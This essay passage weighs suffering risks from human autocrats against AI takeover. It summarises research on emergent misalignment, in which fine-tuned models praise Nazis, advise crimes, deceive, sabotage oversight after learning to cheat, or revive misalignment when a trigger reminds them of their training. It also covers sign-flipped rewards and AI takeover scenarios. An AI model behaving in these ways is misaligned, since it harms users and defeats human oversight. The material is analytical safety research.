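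Estimates of psychopathy, which combines callousness with antisocial and often reckless behaviour, depend heavily on the test. A meta-analysis of 16 samples, covering 11,497 people, found a rate of 4.5% across all tests but 1.2% with the best-known checklist, which gives a lot of weight to crime. Estimates of narcissistic personality disorder vary even more. In one survey of 43,093 American adults, 6.2% had it if at least one symptom had to cause problems in their lives, and 1% if every symptom had to. Neither condition is the same as wanting people to suffer. A psychopath who feels nothing for his victims may have no interest in them once he has what he wants.

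These tests may also miss the people who would be most dangerous as rulers. *Reimagining malevolence* points out that the tests identify people whose harmfulness is most obvious, while psychopaths with good self-control may do more damage over the long run. Althaus and Baumann add that a clever, malevolent person can lie on a questionnaire, and they would like psychologists to develop tests that people can't cheat.

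Some evidence suggests that dark traits are more common among people with power. The psychopathy meta-analysis found a rate of 12.9% in groups of managers, executives and other professionals. According to *What is malevolence?*, candidates for German state parliaments scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a five-point scale of dark traits. But candidates and students differ in many other ways, and neither finding is much evidence about dictators. The essay warns that an autocracy like North Korea might select so strongly for malevolence that its frequency among ordinary people hardly matters.

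People seeking power may often have to choose between hurting someone and giving up an opportunity, which would hold back kind people. But people who enjoy hurting others wouldn't necessarily do best. One participant in a later discussion compared this to baseball, where everybody has to run but loving to run doesn't make you a star. A sadist may waste effort on revenge, get a bad reputation and fail to keep allies. So we should probably expect rulers to be unusually willing to cause suffering, but be much less confident that they want it for its own sake.

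That difference matters for Habryka's argument because a ruler who was only willing to cause suffering would usually stop once it became useless, while one who wanted it would have to change his values before he stopped. *What is malevolence?* cites a study in which even people with strong dark traits rated those traits below the midpoint on a likeability scale. This offers some hope, since they might gladly get rid of the traits if they could. But the essay also describes *malignant narcissism*, which includes sadism the person is comfortable with, and notes that many dictators have been suspected of having it.

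Habryka is sceptical of much of this research. He thinks caring about others is on a spectrum, like most things in biology, and doubts that anyone has no concern for anybody. Steven Byrnes replied that a spectrum alone gives no reason for optimism, because it can run from compassion through indifference to pleasure in someone's pain. Another commenter pointed to criminals who blackmail children online into hurting themselves and tell each other how much they enjoy it. Habryka guessed that their motives would look different on closer inspection, but said he hadn't looked into the details. He may be right that nobody is indifferent to everyone, but a ruler could love his family and still want other people to suffer.

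### Would domination and hatred survive reflection?

Thane Ruthenis disagreed with Habryka about what people like Putin enjoy. He argued that many people get a thrill from terrorising others that admiration can't give them, so they would want to be tyrants even if they could rule securely without terror. Others, he said, enjoy having a group that everyone is allowed to treat cruelly. He wasn't sure whether such wishes would survive reflection, but he thought the danger was so great that he expected a future under Putin to be worse than extinction. A second commenter said they knew many people like this, often winners of scholarships for "leadership potential", who bragged about being cold-blooded killers in business and amateur sport.

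Habryka accepted that Putin might keep some people to terrorise, but doubted that he would want ever more of them. He also doubted that the ideal victims would be able to suffer, for the same reason he thinks the ideal meat cow would feel nothing. The idea that Putin would fill the universe with terrified people sounded to him more like something people say about an enemy than a wish a real person is likely to have.

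Habryka thinks a ruler would have to care about other minds in unusual depth to fill the universe with suffering slaves, since otherwise simple imitations would do. A commenter found this one-sided, because the same should be true of happy people. If imitations can replace a ruler's admirers, they can also replace his friends and descendants, and the future would lose most of its good as well as its suffering. Habryka could answer that people usually want their children to be really happy, while a vain man wants only applause. That seems plausible for vanity, but less so for a man who wants to break somebody's will, because he may care just as much that his victim's will is real.

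Another commenter hoped that technology could give a sadist the thrill without a victim. The commenter distinguished things we want only because they feel good, such as watching films, from things we want even when they don't, such as looking after our children. If the ruler wants domination only for the feeling, he could have an even more intense feeling of power and leave everyone else alone, though the commenter wasn't confident enough in this idea to risk the world on it. Habryka objected that nearly any wish can be redescribed as a wish for the pleasure of fulfilling it. Experiments mentioned in *What is malevolence?* also suggest that sadistic people care whether the victim is really suffering, which counts against the idea.

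Sotala thought that hatred might grow without limit. Habryka had argued that only someone with odd beliefs would torture a trillion copies of an enemy, Bob, instead of just Bob himself. Sotala replied that obsessive hatred doesn't involve such beliefs. In Sotala's example, a ruler gives Bob the worst pain possible and is furious that Bob isn't suffering more. Since the pain can't get any worse, the ruler can only make more Bobs, and each new copy brings brief relief. Sotala could also imagine someone creating a trillion victims as a joke, just as people have posted flashing images on a forum for epileptics.

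Habryka called the obsession a dysfunctional loop that few people would endorse if they thought about it. Sotala agreed that some people would be glad to lose it. But he argued that a man with a strong enough hatred would notice that giving it up would mean less pain for Bob, so he would deliberately reflect only in ways that preserved it. If Sotala is right, more intelligence wouldn't help, because the ruler would use it to protect the hatred.

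Someone who simply enjoys cruelty might not need an obsession. One commenter suggested that such a person could find as much beauty and variety in torture as others find in art, and would keep wanting new victims as an art lover keeps wanting new paintings. Habryka agreed that his argument about Bob doesn't cover such people. He relies instead on their being extremely rare, and he gave his 3% for Putin when making this point.

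Ruthenis also described a selfish ruler who might save most of the universe's resources to prolong his own life, and keep a small circle of people who lived and died at his whim. That universe would contain about as much terror as happiness, with no distant galaxies of flourishing people to make up for the terror. Habryka answered that almost everybody wants children, and wants their children to have children, which would eventually fill the cosmos. A million people who doubled their numbers every century would become a quadrillion in about 3,000 years. But the ruler would have to let them leave, and if he wanted to live forever, he might see billions of independent descendants as rivals for the same energy.

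This small tyranny would score close to zero on Forethought's scale, perhaps slightly below. It would be a terrible place to live and would come out worse in the comparison of positive value, but it would not be an s-risk.

### A longer reply, and the order in which a ruler learns

A response to Habryka posted on LessWrong in May 2026 argued that a ruler's final values could depend on the order in which he gained knowledge and the ability to rewrite his own mind. If Hitler first learned everything about economics, sociology and psychology, he might realise that Jews hadn't caused the things he blamed on them, feel embarrassed, and give up his antisemitism. But if he first gained the ability to rewrite his own mind, he might worry that learning more would make him sympathise with Jews, so he might make his Nazi ideals permanent.

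One critic objected that it would be irrational to fix a hatred in place. If Hitler hated Jews only because he thought they caused harm, then keeping the hatred would get in the way of whatever he really wanted. The author replied that Hitler might have come to enjoy feeling superior, and would go on enjoying it after losing his original reasons. Another critic pointed out that Yudkowsky's original proposal considers many ways a person's reflection could go, so it wouldn't depend on a single order of events. But a dictator doesn't have to follow it. He would change his mind in some particular order, which he might choose himself.

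The response also rejected Habryka's assumption that few people would still be cruel as well-informed, secure gods. It put their share at 5% to 50% of humanity, and higher among the powerful, though this was a guess with no data behind it. If the guess is right, ranking Putin at the 90th percentile for evil isn't reassuring. He would be just outside the group if it were the cruellest 5% of people, but well inside it if it were the cruellest 20%. Others in the discussion guessed lower. One thought that fewer than 5% of people would want suffering on a large scale after reflecting. Another guessed that about 1% have more sadism than empathy when they are under no pressure, and that this might rise to 10% among people who gained godlike power.

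A third group might ruin the future without being cruel. Someone who thinks that death gives life meaning and that intelligence makes people unhappy could make everyone permanently mortal and limit their intelligence. Someone who wants to end all suffering could end all life, as Smart's world-exploder would. Others might accidentally damage their own minds while trying to improve them. These people would do badly in a comparison of positive value, but most wouldn't cause vast suffering, and the one who ended all life would prevent it.

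The author expected that a kind person would use new powers to become kinder, while someone who didn't care about others would see no reason to start. The author therefore preferred combining many people's values to trusting one person's. The kind members of the group would insist on decent treatment for everyone, and the indifferent ones might go along as long as nobody bothered them. Human autocracy would lack that safeguard, even if the autocrat were no worse than the average member of the group.

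### Would he reflect at all?

Habryka's 90% estimate assumes that Putin has reflected for a long time with good advice. Zach Stein-Perlman was more worried that there was a good chance Putin would never use new technology to reflect deeply. People dislike changing their minds, and a dictator could dismiss any advice that sounded strange, contradicted his convictions or implied that he was a bad man. If there were only a 40% chance that he would reflect, the chance of a good future by that route would be 36% on Habryka's estimate, which doesn't cover the other 60% of cases.

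Habryka found it hard to imagine Putin staying the same. He argued that Putin understands the value of intelligence and information and probably doesn't want to die, so Putin could make himself smarter over centuries, as slowly as he liked, and would be unlikely to choose to become less intelligent. Habryka concluded that Putin would have to make a deliberate effort to avoid changing for thousands of years.

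A commenter answered that a ruler could become much more intelligent without ever questioning his values. He might even deliberately keep them from changing, since any change would look like a loss by his present values. Another commenter noted that many people who are good at gaining power have been awful at philosophy and uninterested in anyone else's welfare. Superhuman intelligence would help Putin get what he wants, but it might not lead him to question his goals.

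Some rulers might also find reflection painful. A narcissist could instead surround himself with more and more admirers while believing he was becoming wiser. *What is malevolence?* describes Amy Carlson, a cult leader who believed she was a deity called Mother God. At least twice she seems to have realised she was an ordinary person, once while crying in front of her followers, but she didn't stay convinced. An AI eager to please could help a ruler dismiss every such moment of doubt.

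A commenter who sided with Habryka thought that most hatred and malice come from feeling unsafe, tying one's worth to someone else's failure, or fearing abandonment. A ruler with nothing to fear might slowly outgrow them, especially if his advisers helped him find things he liked better, without forcing him. Someone else thought this might work for most people but not for psychopaths. A ruler used to watching for plots might also find sudden safety disorienting.

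Habryka had a similar disagreement with Althaus's work on fanaticism. He objected that it describes fanatics as people who defend their beliefs at all costs, but then arrives at hundreds of millions of them mostly by counting people who support violence for a cause. In his experience, most people caught up in such movements become much milder when the people around them change. Defenders replied that the work describes an extreme type, and that a person's surroundings may never change if the movement stays in power. Dictators are a serious problem for Habryka's argument, because his best evidence that fanatics can change is that they respond to the people around them, and a dictator chooses those people.

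Habryka agreed with Stein-Perlman that much depends on how Putin came to power. Habryka had imagined a Putin with a powerful AI that was substantially aligned with him and would keep him from making stupid mistakes. He said things would probably go much more stupidly in most worlds where Putin ended up in charge, and that his essay wasn't meant to defend those worlds. A comparison of real human autocracies with AI takeovers has to include them.

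The AI side of the comparison may also change. Habryka compares Putin with AIs like today's Claude or ChatGPT, left to pursue their own values without human supervision. One commenter accepted that Putin might be the better choice now. But the commenter argued that if developers had learned by 2030 to make AI reliably obey one person, they would probably also have learned a great deal about giving an AI good values, and would know no more about human rulers than they do today. The commenter would then prefer to trust the AI. This argument supports putting a carefully designed AI in charge, but gives much less support to an AI that took over against its makers' wishes.

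### One victim in a paradise

One commenter, whom Habryka remembered as leaning towards negative utilitarianism, would rather have no future at all than create a paradise in which one person was tortured for as long as physically possible. The commenter was less certain when people who already exist want the paradise, because he thought their wishes counted too. He would accept a real risk of vast suffering if humanity as a whole would choose that risk without anyone knowing which life they would get, especially if people could opt out.

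Habryka was surprised that a single victim could be enough. He assumed that some large number of happy lives must make up for one tortured life, and that the only question was how large. When another commenter also put preventing eternal torture ahead of creating a good future, Habryka replied that most people would gladly accept a wonderful life that included a tenth of a second of torture once every 10,000 years. He thought the proportion of torture in a future like Putin's would probably be lower still.

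A tenth of a second of agony in 10,000 years is about one part in 3 trillion. One person in constant agony among 3 trillion happy people is the same proportion, so if only the proportion matters, anyone who would accept the first should accept the second. The commenter answered that this depends on three assumptions: that endless torture is no different from a great many separate tenths of a second of it, that we can add up good and bad moments across a life, and that we can add them up across different people.

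People can reasonably doubt each of these. A tenth of a second is too short for dread or despair, which may be much of what makes torture so terrible. And unlike a person who accepts a brief pain for the sake of his own long, happy life, the one victim gets nothing in return. Popper made a similar point when he denied that one man's pleasure could outweigh another man's pain. The commenter admitted that his own view has some hard consequences, but thought Habryka's did too.

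Learning more about Putin wouldn't settle this disagreement. Two people could agree that he would torture a handful of enemies forever and fill the galaxies with happy families, yet one would call that future a triumph and the other would prefer an empty universe. Habryka's argument that hatred doesn't grow with resources would reassure only the first person. For the second, keeping one enemy alive on Earth to be tortured is enough to ruin the future, and far more people would want to do that than would want to torture a trillion copies of an enemy.

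## A sign error and a narrow fine-tune: how an AI could come to value harm

An AI that wanted only paperclips would have no enemies to torture. It might run minds in pain if they were useful, like the indifferent AI in the factory-farming example, but it would not value the pain itself. Davidson's hope that AI rule would involve less cruelty rests partly on this idea. In the LessWrong discussion of his Forethought essay, one commenter added that extinction caused by an AI could be better than rule by people willing to inflict severe suffering.

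The indifferent-AI argument starts from the enormous number of goals an AI could have. Few of them concern minds at all, and fewer still aim to increase suffering, so an AI whose goals had nothing to do with ours would be very unlikely to want anyone to suffer. *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) offers a similar reason for hope, since avoiding some terrible outcomes should be easier than achieving one very specific good one.

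But developers don't pick goals at random. They train AI systems on human writing and judgements, which contain detailed information about what people hate. A programming mistake, or training that rewards the wrong behaviour, could lead an AI to pursue those things, and both have already happened on a small scale.

### A model that learned to write the worst text

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early attempt at OpenAI to train a language model, a version of GPT-2, on human judgements. One of the model's tasks was to continue excerpts from books in a positive and happy way.

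Labellers from the data company Scale AI read an excerpt with four possible continuations and chose the best one. The researchers used these choices to train a separate network, the *reward model*, to predict which text labellers would prefer. They then used reinforcement learning to make the language model write text that the reward model scored highly.

A language model that pursues only a high score can find nonsense that the reward model happens to like. When the researchers let one do this, it wrote strings such as "easily easily easily". They therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

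R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the probability the new model assigns to the text, ρ is the probability the original model assigns to it, and β sets the size of the penalty. The penalty lowers the score of text that the new model is much more likely to write than the original was.

While reorganising the code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so the model now earned the most for text that people would rate worst. That would normally have produced gibberish. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, and the result was a model that aimed for negative text while still writing natural English. (Ziegler and colleagues don't explain how the two reversals combined. Simply reversing the whole formula would have rewarded the model for drifting away from natural language.)

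The instructions told labellers to treat sexually explicit or offensive continuations as strongly negative, even if they were cheerful. The reversed model soon wrote nothing but explicit text, even when the excerpt was innocent. The researchers were asleep while it trained and discovered the problem only after training finished. They suggested that any labeller should be able to halt a run, as Toyota's workers can pull a cord to stop the assembly line.

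A rule meant to keep the model decent had determined what the reversed model wrote. An AI with no learned idea of what people dislike couldn't fail in this way. Reversing a paperclip-maker's goal would make it try to minimise paperclips, which is no crueller than trying to maximise them.

The 2019 error only produced obscene text, and anyone who read a page of it would have known that something was wrong. A reversed goal might be harder to notice in an AI clever enough to realise that people would correct it. But developers now know about this kind of bug, and a sign error is easy to test for. Hostility that nobody programmed, even by accident, may be harder to rule out.

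### From insecure code to praise for Nazis

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further. They used 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. The resulting model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice when asked questions unrelated to code. They called this effect *emergent misalignment*.

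Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced this at OpenAI by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Every set of bad advice made the model broadly misaligned, while the matching good advice did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice.

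Reinforcement learning had the same effect on a reasoning model, o3-mini, when an automatic grader rewarded it for wrong answers. A reward is only a number, so it gives a model much less information than a written example does. Wang and colleagues therefore suspect that the training draws on something already in the model. Some of these models described themselves in their written reasoning as having a "bad boy persona". Models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage human oversight, but they did not become broadly misaligned.

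To find the cause, Wang and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features that researchers can try to interpret. Of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that most strongly controlled the misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm and satire. Strengthening the toxic persona made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

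Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters from the ordinary text it first trains on, including villains. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to hand over dangerous code without a warning, so training on such code makes the model more likely to act like a villain in other ways too.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of these characters. In four models whose internal workings are open to researchers, they raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62% by strengthening single features. When they searched a million web documents for text connected with the features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

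So this hostility seems to come from human writing, and a small amount of bad training can bring it out. The indifferent-AI argument may still hold for an AI with alien goals, but it is much less reassuring about the AIs companies are building.

### Remedies, and misalignment they can hide

Emergent misalignment looked easy to fix at first. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their misaligned code model on about 120 examples of secure code, and misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. Mixing good examples with the bad ones also helped. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes fine-tuning six models on an even mix of bad advice and ordinary conversation. Only one became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18%.

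In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that these remedies can hide the problem. They fine-tuned models on mixtures of good and bad data, then asked them ordinary questions unrelated to the training and questions that contained a reminder of it. For models trained on poisonous fish recipes, the reminder might be a mention of a fishing trip. For models trained on insecure code, it might be an instruction to format the answer like code.

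| Model and share of bad data | Misaligned on ordinary questions | Misaligned when reminded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous recipes | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three questions |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Models trained first on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation still gave misaligned answers when prompts contained reminders of the code. Dubiński and colleagues also tested *inoculation prompting*, in which developers add an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, such as a statement that cheating is allowed. The examples then give the model less evidence that it is a villain. Anthropic has used this method to train its own models.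 In these experiments, inoculation prompting prevented misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but instructions that resembled the original one could bring those answers back, even if the new instructions meant the opposite. The problem was smaller but still present when models learned from their own answers or from examples that included reasoning.

For an AI ruler, gaining control of the world might itself serve as the reminder. If it resembled the stories in which villains win, a model that had always behaved well might start behaving like a villain.

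### Hostile words and stable goals

A model may produce text about wanting to enslave humanity without having a lasting goal of doing so. A lasting goal would show up in many situations, guide long plans and survive at least some attempts to remove it. Most of the evidence suggests that the hostility in these experiments falls well short of this.

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data. They asked each version each of 350 questions ten times, and then asked which description fit it better, one of an aligned AI or one of a misaligned AI. The versions trained on bad advice about finance, medicine and extreme sports gave at least one harmful answer to 87–93% of the questions, and nearly always chose the misaligned description. Those trained on insecure code, security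 advice and legal advice gave harmful answers to 65–97% of the questions but always chose the aligned description.

So asking a model about its values can mislead, because it may call itself evil while staying in character, or call itself good and still be dangerous. The harmful answers were also inconsistent, and all of the versions looked much worse when the researchers counted the most harmful of ten answers instead of a single one.

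*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical still. A few good examples seemed to cure misalignment almost immediately in its experiments, but after the researchers evened out surface features of the data, they could repeatedly push models back and forth between good and bad behaviour. They found little evidence of a stable change inside the models and suspect that part of the effect comes from how people build the datasets and tests. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found the effect broad but uneven. They could use a model's internal activity before the narrow training to partly predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards.

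The tests also measure much more than a wish for suffering. Wang and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if it shows an intention to harm or control people, or if it encourages illegal or unethical acts, so recommending a Ponzi scheme counts as much as wanting to torture enemies. About five of their 44 test questions concern power, including one that asks what the model would do as ruler of the world. We can't tell from these tests how often a hostile model would want victims, or whether it would want more of them as its resources grew.

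These results do show that developers can produce a hostile character without intending to. In the earlier invented comparison, an extra 1.5 percentage points of risk from accidental hostility would make AI rule as likely as human rule to cause vast suffering. Human rule would then be better because it would create more good. We can't tell from today's experiments whether the real added risk is ten times larger or a thousand times smaller.

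### The near-miss argument

Brian Tomasik argued on his website, Reducing Suffering, that an AI could be especially dangerous if developers almost succeeded in giving it human values. He calls this a *near miss* and gives two examples. In *SignFlip*, an AI understands human values perfectly, but a cosmic ray reverses the sign of its goal, so it fills every galaxy it can reach with whatever humans consider worst. In *MisconfiguredMinds*, people ask an AI to create as many happy creatures as possible, but it slightly misunderstands happiness and fills the cosmos with minds that have severe depression or anxiety. Each would suffer far less than a victim of SignFlip, because the AI isn't trying to hurt anyone.

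A paperclip-maker would do neither. Tomasik compares near misses to an email from the 2016 US presidential campaign. Hackers had sent a fake security warning to Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, and a staff member who meant to call it "illegitimate" typed "legitimate", which did more harm than a reply of gibberish would have.

Tomasik also gives a rough calculation. Suppose the future will by default contain about a millionth of the suffering it could. An AI that opposes suffering could then remove at most that millionth, while a reversed version could add almost all the rest. If the chance of a reversal is greater than one in a million, giving the AI this concern makes things worse on average. Someone who wants more paperclips doesn't have this problem, because the future will probably contain very few compared with the number it could, so a reversed AI would have few to remove.

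He calls the calculation simplistic and doesn't treat it as a reason to oppose concern for suffering. The calculation assumes that a reversed AI would pursue its goal as competently as the original would have, and that nobody would notice the error in time.

If near misses are the main danger, alignment research could make things worse before it makes them better. The risk of a near miss would be close to zero with no research, because AIs would be like the paperclip-maker, and zero with perfect research. It is greatest somewhere in between, and Tomasik doesn't know whether more research would now raise or lower it. If he is right, some takeovers by AIs that were almost aligned could be the worst of all, although one of Davidson's commenters gave a reason to expect them to be less bad.

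The word "near" can mislead here, because a sign error is a tiny change to a program but reverses the AI's ranking of every outcome. The theorem from Cross and colleagues about small errors therefore doesn't apply to SignFlip, which gets nearly every possible state wrong. More ordinary mistakes, such as caring too much about tidiness or too little about privacy, don't make torture a goal.

An AI whose values are close to human ones in the ordinary sense might also be safer than an indifferent one. Tomasik points out that the AI in MisconfiguredMinds may have learned enough about human values to avoid the worst agony, such as torture, while a paperclip-maker would simulate torture if that were useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that teaching an AI human values cuts the risk of vast by-product suffering from 0.5% to 0.1%. If all catastrophes were equally bad, the teaching would reduce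 expected suffering unless it added a near-miss risk of more than 0.4%. But if a sign flip were a thousand times worse than the by-products, the teaching would increase expected suffering if it added a sign-flip risk of more than four in a million.

*The moral blind spot in AI governance* raises a different problem, which is that human values may not be a good target. An AI that perfectly shared our present values could make our moral blind spots permanent. If a society tolerates factory farms, for example, its AI might run them efficiently. Much of the resulting suffering would come from successful alignment.

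Tomasik thinks values may drift more safely in humans than in AIs, because human brains are similar to one another and our instincts probably prevent the most extreme changes. He finds it hard to imagine most people wanting as much suffering as is physically possible, but he also notes that many religious believers have considered eternal torment just. A typing error is very unlikely to reverse a human autocrat's values, but he could still come to want people tormented forever.

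### What models do when an animal is in the way

Most of today's models seem to know that suffering is bad but to give it little weight unless someone reminds them. In *HarvestBench*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026) tested this with a computer game in which nine models drive tractors to harvest corn. When an animal blocks the way, a model can drive over it without using extra fuel or go around it, which usually takes 2 units of fuel out of roughly 200. The tractors have more than enough fuel to finish the harvest.

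In one version of the instructions, Brazilek and colleagues told the models that the game would also score their morality, without saying what that meant. The share of animals the models ran over varied from 0.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 98.8% for GPT-4o mini, but it was below 6% for five of the six models that reasoned before answering. Without the reference to morality, all six ran over more than 84%. They avoided almost all rocks in both versions, because hitting a rock damages the tractor.

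This resembles the behaviour of people who vote against hen cages and then buy the cheapest eggs. Most of the reasoning models could work out that a moral driver would spare the animals, but they didn't act on it when the instructions mentioned only corn and teamwork. Adding four lines about how the tractor works weakened the effect of the reminder, raising Claude Sonnet 5's rate from 3% to 18% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 4% to 39%.

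All nine models ran over wild animals more often than farm animals. Brazilek and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were partly protecting the farmer's property. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) describes an earlier test in which leading models recognised, but rarely condemned, statements that treat animals as less important because of their species.

The models may have cared less because they knew it was a game, although the instructions told them to act as if it were real. The game also measures killing, not suffering. Still, it gives a small example of how systems that have read a great deal of moral philosophy can cause harm as a by-product, without any hostility.

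### Do models agree more about bads than goods?

The asymmetry of agreement predicts that AIs with different training will agree more about terrible outcomes than about the best ones. No study seems to have tested this directly, and the closest evidence gives the prediction little support.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) examined ten reward models of the kind developers use to train AIs. It compared the models' scores for about 7,500 things and ideas with rankings from a website where more than 12,000 people had voted on pairs of them. Agreement was 0.19 for the 100 items that people ranked highest and 0.08 for the 100 they ranked lowest, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. People ranked the Holocaust last, while most of the reward models placed it substantially higher.

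This result may not contradict the asymmetry, even though it appears to, because the test measured how well models and people agree on the *order* of the worst items. Two judges can agree that genocide and torture are both terrible and still rank them differently. The models were also scoring answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, so a low score may only mean that a word doesn't suit the question. Some of the lowest scores went to words for groups of people, perhaps because training against offensive text had taught the models to avoid those words. If a bug reversed the sign of such a reward model's scores, an AI trained on them would pursue a rather distorted version of what humans consider worst.

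Reward models also disagree about the greatest thing. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that reward models built on Google's Gemma favour words like "love", while those built on Meta's Llama give relatively more weight to words like "freedom", even after identical training on human preferences. The two families still differed when the question was about the worst thing.

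*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) measured how ten models treat their users. Their success at avoiding harm varied much more (29.8% to 68.4%) than their success at doing good (59.2% to 75.1%). But these scores measure behaviour, so all ten models might still have values that count harming a user as bad, and differ only in how reliably they avoid it.

Any direct test would have to deal with how unstable these measurements are. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that more capable models choose between outcomes more consistently. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a single ranking for each model and subject predicted 94.4% of new choices on average, but the study reports a gap between these preferences and what the models do. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) concludes that no single ranking can explain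 all of a model's inconsistencies, and that two models can agree overall while disagreeing in detail. According to *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026), 87.6% of what seems distinctive about a model's preferences changes with the measurement method.

A better study might use 200 outcomes, half bad and half good. The good ones should be about as extreme as the bad ones, and the descriptions should use equally common words, because reward models tend to favour familiar words. The study should include some outcomes that people dispute, such as endless pain for a murderer, or a galaxy of tiny minds in brief bliss. Researchers would put all 200 to at least 20 models from different developers, and to a sample of people.

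They would ask whether each outcome is better or worse than nothing happening, and separately which of two bad outcomes is worse and which of two good ones is better. The asymmetry could hold for the first question but not for these comparisons. To avoid depending on one method, they could combine choices, ratings and a game like HarvestBench in which preventing harm requires giving something up.

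They would also need to ask every question twice, because each model might answer more consistently about bads than about goods. Suppose that different models' rankings correlate at 0.6 for bads and 0.4 for goods, which looks like more agreement about bads. If each model's own rankings correlate at 0.9 from one day to the next for bads and only 0.6 for goods, then after a rough correction for this noise, agreement between models is about 0.67 for both.

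Since the claim is about reflection, the models should then be given the best arguments on each side and answer again. Agreement would still be hard to interpret, because nearly all models are trained on much the same text. Training a few small models on text without moral discussion would help show whether the agreement comes from the arguments or from the shared training text.

The study should also include models with emergent misalignment. Some of them might rank torture as the worst outcome, just as other models do, and then choose it in the game. If so, an AI's agreement with us about the worst outcomes would not be enough to prevent them, because a hostile AI could use the same ranking to decide what to do.

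## Threats, and a voter who wants others to suffer

People who dread an outcome will give up a lot to prevent it, so anyone who knows this can exploit them by threatening to cause it. Such threats could lead to vast suffering even in a world where almost everyone thinks it terrible. This could happen even under a plan that Yudkowsky designed to be fair to everybody.

### A parliament for all of humanity

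Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in its original sense, is a plan that combines many people's extrapolated values. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes a version in which a superintelligent AI acts wherever those values agree. For example, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, but people might still differ about pizza toppings. The AI would prevent people from being turned into paperclips and let them choose their own toppings. The example relies on people agreeing more about disasters than about treats.

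The AI also needs a rule for wishes that conflict. In 2016 Yudkowsky suggested adapting one that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had sketched in 2009 for someone unsure which moral theory is right. In Bostrom's version, delegates for each theory bargain and vote in an imaginary parliament. In Yudkowsky's, the delegates represent people, and a minority can concentrate its influence on whatever it cares about most. He thought this would protect animals. Few people would gain much from hurting them once a superintelligence could provide everything else, so a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent the harm.

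The delegates must bargain as if a lottery would pick one of their votes to decide everything, although no lottery takes place. Thomas Cederborg showed in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) that this rule gives extra influence to anyone who wants others to be hurt.

For example, a parliament might have three members. Ann and Carol want a good future. Bill, like the people who would create hell, sincerely believes that everyone else deserves to suffer. The table gives invented values for three outcomes.

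| Outcome | Ann | Carol | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good future | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lesser punishment of Ann and Carol | −20 | −20 | 60 |
| Maximum punishment of Ann and Carol | −100 | −100 | 100 |

Without a deal, Ann and Carol will vote for the good future and Bill for the maximum punishment. Ann must assume that Bill's vote has a one in three chance of deciding the outcome, so no deal is worth (2/3 × 1) − (1/3 × 100) to her, or about −32.7. The lesser punishment is worth −20, so she and Carol are both better off agreeing to it. Bill expects about 33.3 without a deal and gets 60 with one. All three therefore vote for the lesser punishment, and the AI carries it out. In a simple majority vote, the good future would have won by two to one.

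Bill has this power because he wants something so terrible. If the worst punishment he wanted were worth only −2 to Ann, having no deal would be worth 0 to her, and she would refuse any punishment that left her below 0. As Cederborg puts it in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), the more harm Bill wants to inflict, the more power he gets. His power depends just as much on how Ann and Carol feel about being punished. If they hardly minded, he could get very little out of them.

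The "lesser" punishment could still be horrific. Cederborg imagines the AI creating 10¹⁵ minds for each victim, designing them so that the victim cares about them as much as possible, and tormenting each for 10¹⁵ years. The fanatics might settle for this if the AI could think of something far worse. A reviewer of his post suggested a smaller example with five people, one sadist, cake and spanking.

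Yudkowsky accepted the criticism in a note he added to Arbital in 2023. Suppose 1% of people want to create hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. To the other 99%, the imaginary lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. They would do better to hand over every galaxy in return for a promise of no harm, so the 1% could "steal the entire future". Yudkowsky called this more than enough reason not to base the bargaining on a lottery. He added that anyone who can't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, isn't smart enough to put CEV into practice.

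One per cent may be plausible. In the six-country survey about hell, roughly a tenth or more of participants in every country met the stricter test for wanting to create a hell. But CEV counts the votes people would cast after learning and reflecting, and far fewer of them might then be like Bill.

### Can better rules stop Bill?

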